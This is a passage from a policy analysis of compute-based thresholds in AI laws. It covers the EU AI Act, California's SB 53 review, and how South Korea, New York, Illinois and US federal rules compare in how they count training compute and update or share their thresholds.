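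This exception could become easier to use as the leading models improve. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the largest run takes 10^27 would often have a good case. It would still have to notify the Commission and submit an argument, which the Commission would have to read. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP passes 100 by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning expect, handling rebuttals individually could take much of the Commission's time. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected only a few rebuttals to succeed.

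The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy used in its place;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
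- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The Commission could use this power on a distilled model or one that reasons at length, whatever its compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

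The Commission changes the number itself through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law without passing a new one. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. It sets no date for a review and doesn't specify whether the number should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering the same abilities, while larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

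The threshold was still 10^25 in late August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation published its article. The Commission's 2025 guidelines did not change it, which would have required a delegated act. Raising it tenfold would cut the number of models on Epoch AI's list that are presumed to pose systemic risk from 33 to two, though the Commission could still designate others.

### California's annual review

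California's procedure has a fixed schedule but gives the reviewers less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the legal text published by the department, the model definition should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, the developer definition to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and the "large" category to well-resourced ones.

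Those aims favor raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. They conflict with the legislature's own finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The department can comment on this conflict, but it would have trouble justifying a lower threshold because its instructions are to keep the definition at the frontier.

The department must consider practical factors, such as whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, as well as similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the statute's purposes. It must also consider comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and other parts of government. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions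 Code*, an online record of reports owed to the legislature, showed no report filed by early August.

The legislature makes the final decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the July 2025 version of the bill included this power for the definition of a large developer. Legislators later removed it, among several changes meant to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

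This choice delays changes to the definition. If the legislature acted on a January 2027 recommendation on the same timetable as SB 53, with a signature in September, the new definition would apply from January 2028. At 4.6-fold annual growth, the largest training run would by then be nearly five times as large as when the recommendation was made.

The review can also address problems unrelated to the number. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the law counted the compute behind the original model, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. If the law did not count that compute, companies could deploy models near the frontier with little oversight. Lawfare suggests counting a model's cumulative compute but narrowing which companies qualify as frontier developers. It says the department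 "can update this definition", but the department can only recommend changes.

Who SB 53 covers was still an open question in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report describes the law as partly a way to produce evidence for later policy, which is a good reason not to exclude models too quickly.

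On 18 November the governor released recommendations for much stronger powers. They include independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI systems that design their successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes them as a blueprint for legislation that lawmakers could introduce from 7 December.

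The press release says the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies". A bill would have to define that group. A threshold chosen for transparency reports may not suit a power to shut models down, so it would make sense for the legislature to consider the department's recommendations together with the new duties and choose a threshold for each duty.

### Whether the legal frontier should move

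In a Center for Data Innovation article, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the definition of a frontier model should change as capabilities and efficiency improve. She says the 10^26 compute threshold was meant for a handful of models and is now on course to cover about 200. Developers of harmless models would then have to pay for audits and risk reports, while equally capable models trained with less compute might stay below the threshold. She wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a process for regular updates.

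Maldonado also wants the definition to stay focused on a relatively small number of models. This goal may conflict with basing the definition on dangerous capabilities. If 200 models can help someone cause mass casualties, a definition based on that danger should cover all 200. An authority that raises the threshold to keep the list short would exempt models with abilities it considered dangerous a year earlier.

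A defender of the moving definition could answer that old abilities matter less once they are widespread. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, matches the cyber abilities of the best closed models after six to seven months. Once anyone can download an ability, a strict rule for one company's closed model does little to keep that ability from attackers. But the authority still needs to know whether attackers are using it and whether defences are working. An incident report about a two-year-old model could be just as useful for that as one about a new model.

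There is a strong case for moving the threshold for duties that help an authority discover new dangers, such as detailed testing before release, but a weak one for incident reporting and basic security, which should continue until there is evidence that the danger has passed. The growing number of covered models can be a reason to simplify the forms instead of narrowing the definition.

### Four ways to update

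LawAI, also known as the Institute for Law & AI, warns in LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on that draft, that numerical thresholds are especially likely to go out of date. Governments can update them in four main ways, and each has a different weakness:

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
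| New statute | Slow, often a year or more | High between changes | High, and mostly in public |
| Agency rule | Several months or more | Fairly high with advance notice | Moderate, through lobbying and legislative vetoes |
| Case-by-case designation | Potentially weeks for one model | Low for models near the criteria | High when one company is at stake |
| Automatic formula | Immediate | High with fixed steps, low if a rival's run sets the number | High when legislators write it, lower afterwards |

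A legislature has the clearest authority to decide who bears a duty, and a company can rely on the threshold until the law changes. But legislators have many other subjects to cover, and any bill to amend the definition gives opponents a chance to weaken the duties. California's annual report makes an outdated threshold harder for legislators to ignore, but it doesn't force them to change it.

An agency can act sooner than a legislature and can employ people who understand training methods. The European delegated act is the clearest example, though the Commission also answers to governments that want to attract AI companies. California's abandoned rulemaking power shows that developers may resist this method because it makes change easier. Publishing the evidence for each change would help outsiders see whether the agency was responding to new facts or to lobbying.

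Designation is the only one of the four that can cover a small but dangerous model without also covering hundreds of harmless ones. It best suits unusual cases. If officials used it for every model, as under the classified process in Executive Order 14409, companies would have little basis for planning, and a well-connected developer might be treated more favourably than an unknown one. The criteria in Annex XIII reduce this risk but leave a lot to the Commission's judgement.

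An automatic formula saves officials from making the same decision every year, but its result depends on the index legislators choose. If a threshold of 10^26 rose with the largest training runs, at 4.6-fold a year, it would reach 9.7 × 10^27 after three years. If it rose with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI says has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, it would reach only 1.6 × 10^27. Both formulas would keep raising the threshold even after a breakthrough that let small models do dangerous things.

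I would let an agency change the threshold once a year, on a fixed date and with at least six months' notice, and reserve designation for exceptional models. The agency should have to explain which goal it is pursuing, because either raising or lowering the threshold can count as keeping up with technology. If the agency failed to act, the old threshold would stay in force, which is safer than a formula that drops models from coverage without anyone examining them.

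### Breaks in a data series

Each way of updating also affects the statistics that an authority collects. Suppose a country releases these numbers of models each year:

| Models released | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | 24 | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Above 10^27 operations | 4 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

If the legislature raises the reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 at the start of 2029, the official count of models rises from 24 in 2027 to 40 in 2028, falls to 20 in 2029, and rises to 35 in 2030. The count halves in 2029 even though the number of models above 10^26 grows by half, from 40 to 60. Publishing figures under both definitions for a year only partly solves this problem. In 2029 there are three times as many models above 10^26 as above 10^27, so analysts could multiply later counts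 by three to estimate the number above the old threshold. But that ratio changes as training runs grow. For 2030 the method gives 105 models, about 24 per cent more than the true figure of 85.

An agency that adjusts the threshold every year creates smaller but more frequent breaks, and the errors in the corrections build up. A relative threshold is more misleading because it creates no visible break. In the example, the number of models above the relative threshold barely changes while the number above 10^26 more than triples. The relative count shows how crowded the frontier is but gives almost no information about how fast the industry is growing.

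With case-by-case designation, the number of designated models also depends on how hard officials search for them. If the Commission designated two small models one year and eight the next, the increase could be because more models were dangerous or because it had more staff. The Commission's public list would be much more useful to analysts if it gave the date each model was added and whether it was listed because of its compute or a designation. Models removed after a successful rebuttal should stay in the historical record.

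A separate, lower threshold for short compute returns would avoid a break in the data series when a legislature raises the threshold for heavier duties. In the example, 40 developers (assuming one model each) would file only the short return in 2029, so analysts could still calculate the full series.

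## Comparing thresholds across jurisdictions

A developer that offers one model in the EU, South Korea and California has to check the same training run against several laws. Three American states and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, while the EU sets its threshold at 10^25. Even laws with the same figure can cover different companies, because they differ in which operations they count and whom they bind. The rules also differ in what happens when a developer crosses the threshold.

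### Six rules side by side

South Korea's entry for what counts is based on a ministerial notice that was still a draft in August 2026. Illinois's entry for territorial scope is based on the engrossed bill.

| Rule | Measure | Number | What counts | Who is covered | Effect of crossing | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Work that adds to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions | Providers of general-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Models offered on the EU market, wherever the provider is based |
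| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Settles coverage | Not limited to developers based in California |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | Close to California's approach since the 2026 amendments | Mainly large frontier developers | Settles coverage; large developers need a disclosure statement on file | Models developed, deployed or operated in the state |
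| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | Training operations | Mainly large frontier developers | Settles coverage; the law requires outside evaluation | Similar to New York's |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Secret | Test performance | Developers that volunteer | An official decides; the government can then ask for early access | Depends on who takes part |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute and two other conditions | 10^26 FLOP or more | Training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the model | Meets one of three conditions | Companies anywhere whose AI may affect users in Korea |

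China has no training-compute threshold. It instead requires security assessments and algorithm filings for public AI services that could influence public opinion. The UK has no statutory threshold and relies on voluntary arrangements.

President Biden's 2023 order introduced the 10^26 figure, which is still in use even though President Trump revoked the order. CSIS calls the order the reference point for most of the state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. South Korea's government also had the American figure in mind when it chose its own, a year after the revocation. The agreement on 10^26 therefore comes mostly from copying, and is little independent evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

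### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes AI trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI" subject to safety duties. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, these duties apply only if the model also represents the state of the art and is capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

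A developer whose model meets all three must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life and set up a team to respond to incidents. It must send its documentation to the Ministry of Science and ICT within three months of determining that the model qualifies. After a safety incident, it must send the ministry a first report within 24 hours, another within seven days and a final one within fifteen. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000 at the exchange rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. California's maximum for a single violation is about 50 times as high. According to the guide, the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, except where an AI system has caused serious harm such as a death.

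The draft notice on the safety duties specifies which computation counts. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) quotes the notice as including "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". A developer may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complains that the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution".

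BSA also asks the ministry to wait for a working group that has been reviewing the Act since March 2026. The group is expected to consider, among other things, whether cumulative compute is still an appropriate test. BSA has an obvious interest in delay, but a company would have trouble preparing for a count that depends on an undefined phrase.

According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, a summary of press coverage, the Korean government believed in January 2026 that no current model met its test. Yet when CSIS consulted Epoch AI's estimates in May, it found three models above 10^26, all released in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Either the government doubted the outside estimates, or it thought the models failed one of the other conditions. It could easily have argued the latter for Grok 3, which was almost a year old in January.

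### Why a shared unit is not enough

Some commentary on these laws gets the unit wrong. CSIS and Eichen both describe the thresholds as floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, but the thresholds count total operations. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier Californian example performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would take 2.5 million such clusters. Nobody would apply the law that way, but a regulator that copied the phrase into a form could get answers in two different units.

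Even with the correct unit, a developer must determine which operations count toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, then discards those attempts. The EU's guidelines include discarded data in the count. In South Korea, the developer could argue that the discarded attempts made no substantial contribution, though the ministry might respond that the developer found the good attempts by generating many. California's statute has no list of exceptions that would resolve the question.

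The laws also place duties on different parties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another fine-tunes all its parameters with a further 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26.

- In the EU, the original developer is above 10^25 and has the heavier duties. The second company added only about 6 per cent, well under the one-third guideline for becoming a provider.
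- In California, the original developer is below 10^26 and the second company has used far less than that itself, so probably neither is a frontier developer.
- In South Korea, the second company could have all the duties if the model meets the other two conditions. The guidelines treat retraining at least a third of a model's parameters as a substantial modification, however little compute it takes.

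BSA objects to the Korean result because the company that knows least about the original training would have to assess the risks from that training. BSA would limit the second company's duties to the risks of its own changes. That is fairer to the second company, but nobody would be responsible for assessing the rest of a model that is now above the threshold. The ministry could require the original developer to hand over its records, as Korean rules already do for AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring.

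The legal effect of crossing a threshold also differs by jurisdiction. In California, a model is a frontier model if and only if it passes 10^26 operations. In South Korea, passing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. In the EU, it is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a provider above it can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

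These differences make official counts hard to compare. In May 2026 CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU would presume that all eighteen or so pose systemic risk, California's definition of a frontier model would include only the three above 10^26, and South Korea's view in January implies that its own count was zero. These figures are rough, since CSIS's total is well below the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Even so, someone comparing only the official counts might conclude that Europe had eighteen advanced models and South Korea had none, when developers were offering much the same models in both places.

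### One company under six rules

A hypothetical company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining (the main training run on a large body of text) and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It has revenue of $300 million a year, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has no affiliates. It offers its model in every jurisdiction in the table.

| Rule | If both stages count: 1.1 × 10^26 | If only pretraining counts: 7 × 10^25 |
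|---|---|---|
| EU | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Not covered |
| New York | Not a large developer; probably owes basic reports | Not covered |
| Illinois | Not a large developer; probably owes basic reports | Not covered |
| US federal order | Depends on a secret test and the company's consent | Depends on a secret test and the company's consent |
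| South Korea | Meets the first of three conditions | Not covered |

Pretraining compute alone is seven times the European threshold, so the model clearly exceeds it. The company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk unless it successfully contests the presumption.

In California, the company has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that revenue only determines which developers have additional duties. CSIS misreads SB 53 as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, which would exempt the company altogether. New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold, so their duties for large developers don't apply to the company.

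The company's total is 10 per cent above 10^26, a much smaller margin than the average 1.4-fold gap between the two standard methods of counting. If the other method gave an estimate lower by that factor, the total would be 7.9 × 10^25. The total also falls to 10^26 or less if the company can exclude a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. In the example of a model on both sides of 10^26, generating attempts took about three-quarters of the reinforcement learning compute, so a dispute over whether to count them could by itself decide the case in four of the six rows.

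South Korea would still have to decide whether the model was state of the art and could have widespread effects. Revenue plays no part in that decision, but a foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a representative there if it has total revenue of about $662 million, AI revenue of about $6.6 million or a million daily users in Korea. This company would meet the AI revenue threshold if just 3 per cent of its income came from AI services.

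The possible penalties differ more than the thresholds do. The EU's maximum for this company is €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only $9 million. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000, and California's civil penalty doesn't apply to the company.

None of the six rules uses research spending, although the company spends $1.2 billion on research, four times its revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal does use it, and the company spends enough to be covered whichever way it counts compute, because the proposal's compute threshold is 10^25. A pending Michigan bill would instead use the cost of compute. According to CSIS, the bill covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous year. At Clark's March 2024 prices, pretraining would cost about $49 million and both stages about $76 million.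 To be covered, the company would therefore need to have spent another $24 million to $51 million training other models, which is likely given its research budget.

### A common way of counting

An international standard could specify how to count each stage of training, how to treat discarded attempts and rented teacher models, and how much error to allow. Four of the six results above would then no longer depend on how the law is read. The standard would not align the EU's answer with the others, because the EU's threshold is different.

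Each government would have to adopt the standard in its own way. The Commission could revise its guidelines on counting. South Korea's ministry could write the standard into its notice, which would be easier before companies build their records around other definitions. California's legislature would have to amend the statute.

Counting only pretraining compute would be a bad choice, although the negotiators would find it easiest to agree on because developers can calculate it from the size of the model and its data. The company in the example could pretrain with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and then use any amount of reinforcement learning without crossing 10^26. A broad count would prevent this but take more work to verify. Like the existing thresholds, it would still miss the compute that a finished model uses to reason.

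A standard could avoid much of the argument by defining each stage separately and letting governments decide which ones to add up. South Korea could then exclude discarded attempts and the EU could include them, while both used the same definition of a discarded attempt.

### One return above a low floor

If governments agreed on those definitions, a developer could send every authority the same return, listing the operations used at each stage, the company's revenue and its research spending. The company in the example would report 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and the EU, California and South Korea could each apply their own rules to work out whether it was covered. If California later raised its threshold to 10^27, the return wouldn't need to change.

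The floor has to be below every threshold that the countries use or are likely to adopt. A floor of 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model, would include many small developers. If a short return costs $20,000, as in the earlier invented example, one return for each of the 324 models in Epoch AI's count would cost about $6.5 million in total. Five separate national or state returns for each model would cost about $32 million. To reduce the burden, developers below 10^25 FLOP could report to the nearest power of ten, and those above it could give two significant figures and describe their method.

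South Korea may already have a legal basis for collecting compute figures, because the Act administered by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has an article on surveys, statistics and indicators, separate from the one on safety duties. The American state laws are a weaker starting point, since California's transparency report doesn't have to include a compute total.

Developers would probably resist sharing the figures, since a filing sent to five governments is more likely to leak than one sent to a single regulator. The authorities could limit publication to totals, such as the number of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They would also have to agree on whether one country could use a filing made in another as evidence in court. If it could, a company just over the threshold in one country would have a reason to understate its compute in all of them.

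Raw figures don't show whether a model is state of the art, as South Korea's test requires, or whether it would meet the secret American benchmark. The Commission would also need other evidence to designate a small model. But the return would show each authority which models to ask about, and analysts could compare countries without first adjusting for their different legal definitions.

### Accepting one another's reports

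Governments could also keep their own thresholds but accept reports that developers have already written for another jurisdiction. This is most practical where the required contents are similar. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and an Anthropic proposal. It found four recurring requirements for developers, which are to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

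CSIS says the frameworks agree partly because the same people and companies took part in several of the negotiations. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. These shared origins make it easier for one government to accept another's paperwork, but they may also have led the frameworks to share the same mistakes. CSIS calls the common measures a "minimum common denominator".

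In South Korea, companies that use AI in sensitive fields must try to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Eichen says they can already reuse an assessment written for the EU's AI Act or under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The ministry is developing procedures for recognising particular frameworks. This doesn't extend to the safety duties above 10^26, where fewer companies would be involved but each report would contain more sensitive information.

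Redactions could make published reports less useful to a foreign authority. Gluck notes that a Californian developer can remove trade secrets and security information from its public framework, though it must keep the full version for five years. An authority in Seoul that accepted the public version might not learn how the developer protects its model from theft. It would need a confidential copy of the full version, and probably an agreement on who else could see it.

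Incident reports are harder to reuse across jurisdictions because the deadlines and reportable harms differ. South Korea requires a first notice within 24 hours, much sooner than the normal deadline in California or New York. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's rights, property or health. A developer could send every authority the same short notice within 24 hours and add details later, but it would first have to know that the event was reportable. An infringement of fundamental rights can be reportable in the EU and South Korea without meeting California's definition of a critical safety incident.

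In the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. They also expect governments to want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before release. A test report from another country could provide that confidence only if the government receiving it trusted whoever ran the tests.

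Accepting another jurisdiction's reports also doesn't help when that jurisdiction's rules don't cover the model. If the company in the example counted only pretraining compute, California would have no report to pass to the EU. Recognition would work mainly in the other direction, with the American states accepting parts of what the company had written for the EU.

In February 2025, the OECD launched a framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7 programme that produced the 2023 code of conduct. The framework is the nearest thing to a shared international report. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and help people recognise AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare what companies in different countries say about the same practice, and a company can refer several governments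 to one document.

The OECD framework is voluntary and has no compute threshold. It doesn't provide standardised compute totals, independent checks of the answers or penalties for omissions. It could still be a convenient basis for a common return, because the OECD already has a questionnaire and a place to publish the answers. Governments would have to add compute figures, keep some of them confidential and make the return compulsory under their own laws.

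### Sharing capability tests

Countries could use a common capability threshold only if their testers got similar results. National AI institutes have begun to test models together, which helps them agree on methods. In November 2024, a new international network of these institutes reported its first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The British and American institutes have also tested some models together before release. None of these exercises set a threshold with legal effects.

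Institutes that write their own tests would often score the same model differently even if they made no mistakes. Suppose institutes in two countries each give a model a different random set of 43 problems. If each score has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, as in the earlier FrontierMath example, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × 7.5, or about 10.6. A gap of up to 21 points, about two standard errors, would therefore be unremarkable. One institute could report 50 per cent and the other 70, and a shared threshold of 60 would cover the model in only one of the countries.

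Using the same problems and a shared harness would remove two sources of error. But the American benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a foreign institute cannot run it without American permission. The United States could give allies the result for each model and keep the tasks secret, but the European Commission would have difficulty defending a designation based on a test that neither it nor the provider had seen.

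Two institutes could also link their tests without exchanging tasks, by running the same models through both tests. Both institutes would need access to the models. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not American citizens. On its face, such a directive would exclude most of a foreign institute's staff, so an agreement on joint testing would need an exception for them.

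The most realistic plan is to share an unclassified test for each main danger, keep its tasks sealed, and have every institute run it the same way. Governments could still add their own secret tests. They wouldn't have to agree on a passing score, because each could apply a different legal threshold to the same result, as with a common compute return.

### When thresholds should stay different

CSIS finds that the frameworks agree much less on what the rules should cover than on what developers should do. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks matter and how much harm counts as catastrophic. EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

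Part of this difference makes sense. The state laws cover catastrophes, while the EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and counts a single death as a serious incident. A model well behind the frontier can cause those harms, so a law that covers them has good reason to set a lower compute threshold. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to match California's, its rules on these harms would no longer automatically apply to many of the models that might cause them. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would make more developers report on catastrophes that their models are less likely to cause.

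The threshold should also depend on how much the duty costs developers. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used it. In the earlier invented example, the low threshold suited a cheap form and the high one suited an expensive assessment. By that reasoning, Illinois should set a higher threshold for its evaluations than California sets for its basic reports, yet both laws use 10^26. A single number is easier for developers to remember, but it can't suit both duties equally well.

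Some differences have no such justification. A developer that must report the same loss of control to California and South Korea gains nothing from counting its reinforcement learning compute in two ways to determine whether the duties apply. Governments could first agree on how to count compute and on a basic form for these reports, because each could keep its own threshold and continue regulating the same dangers.
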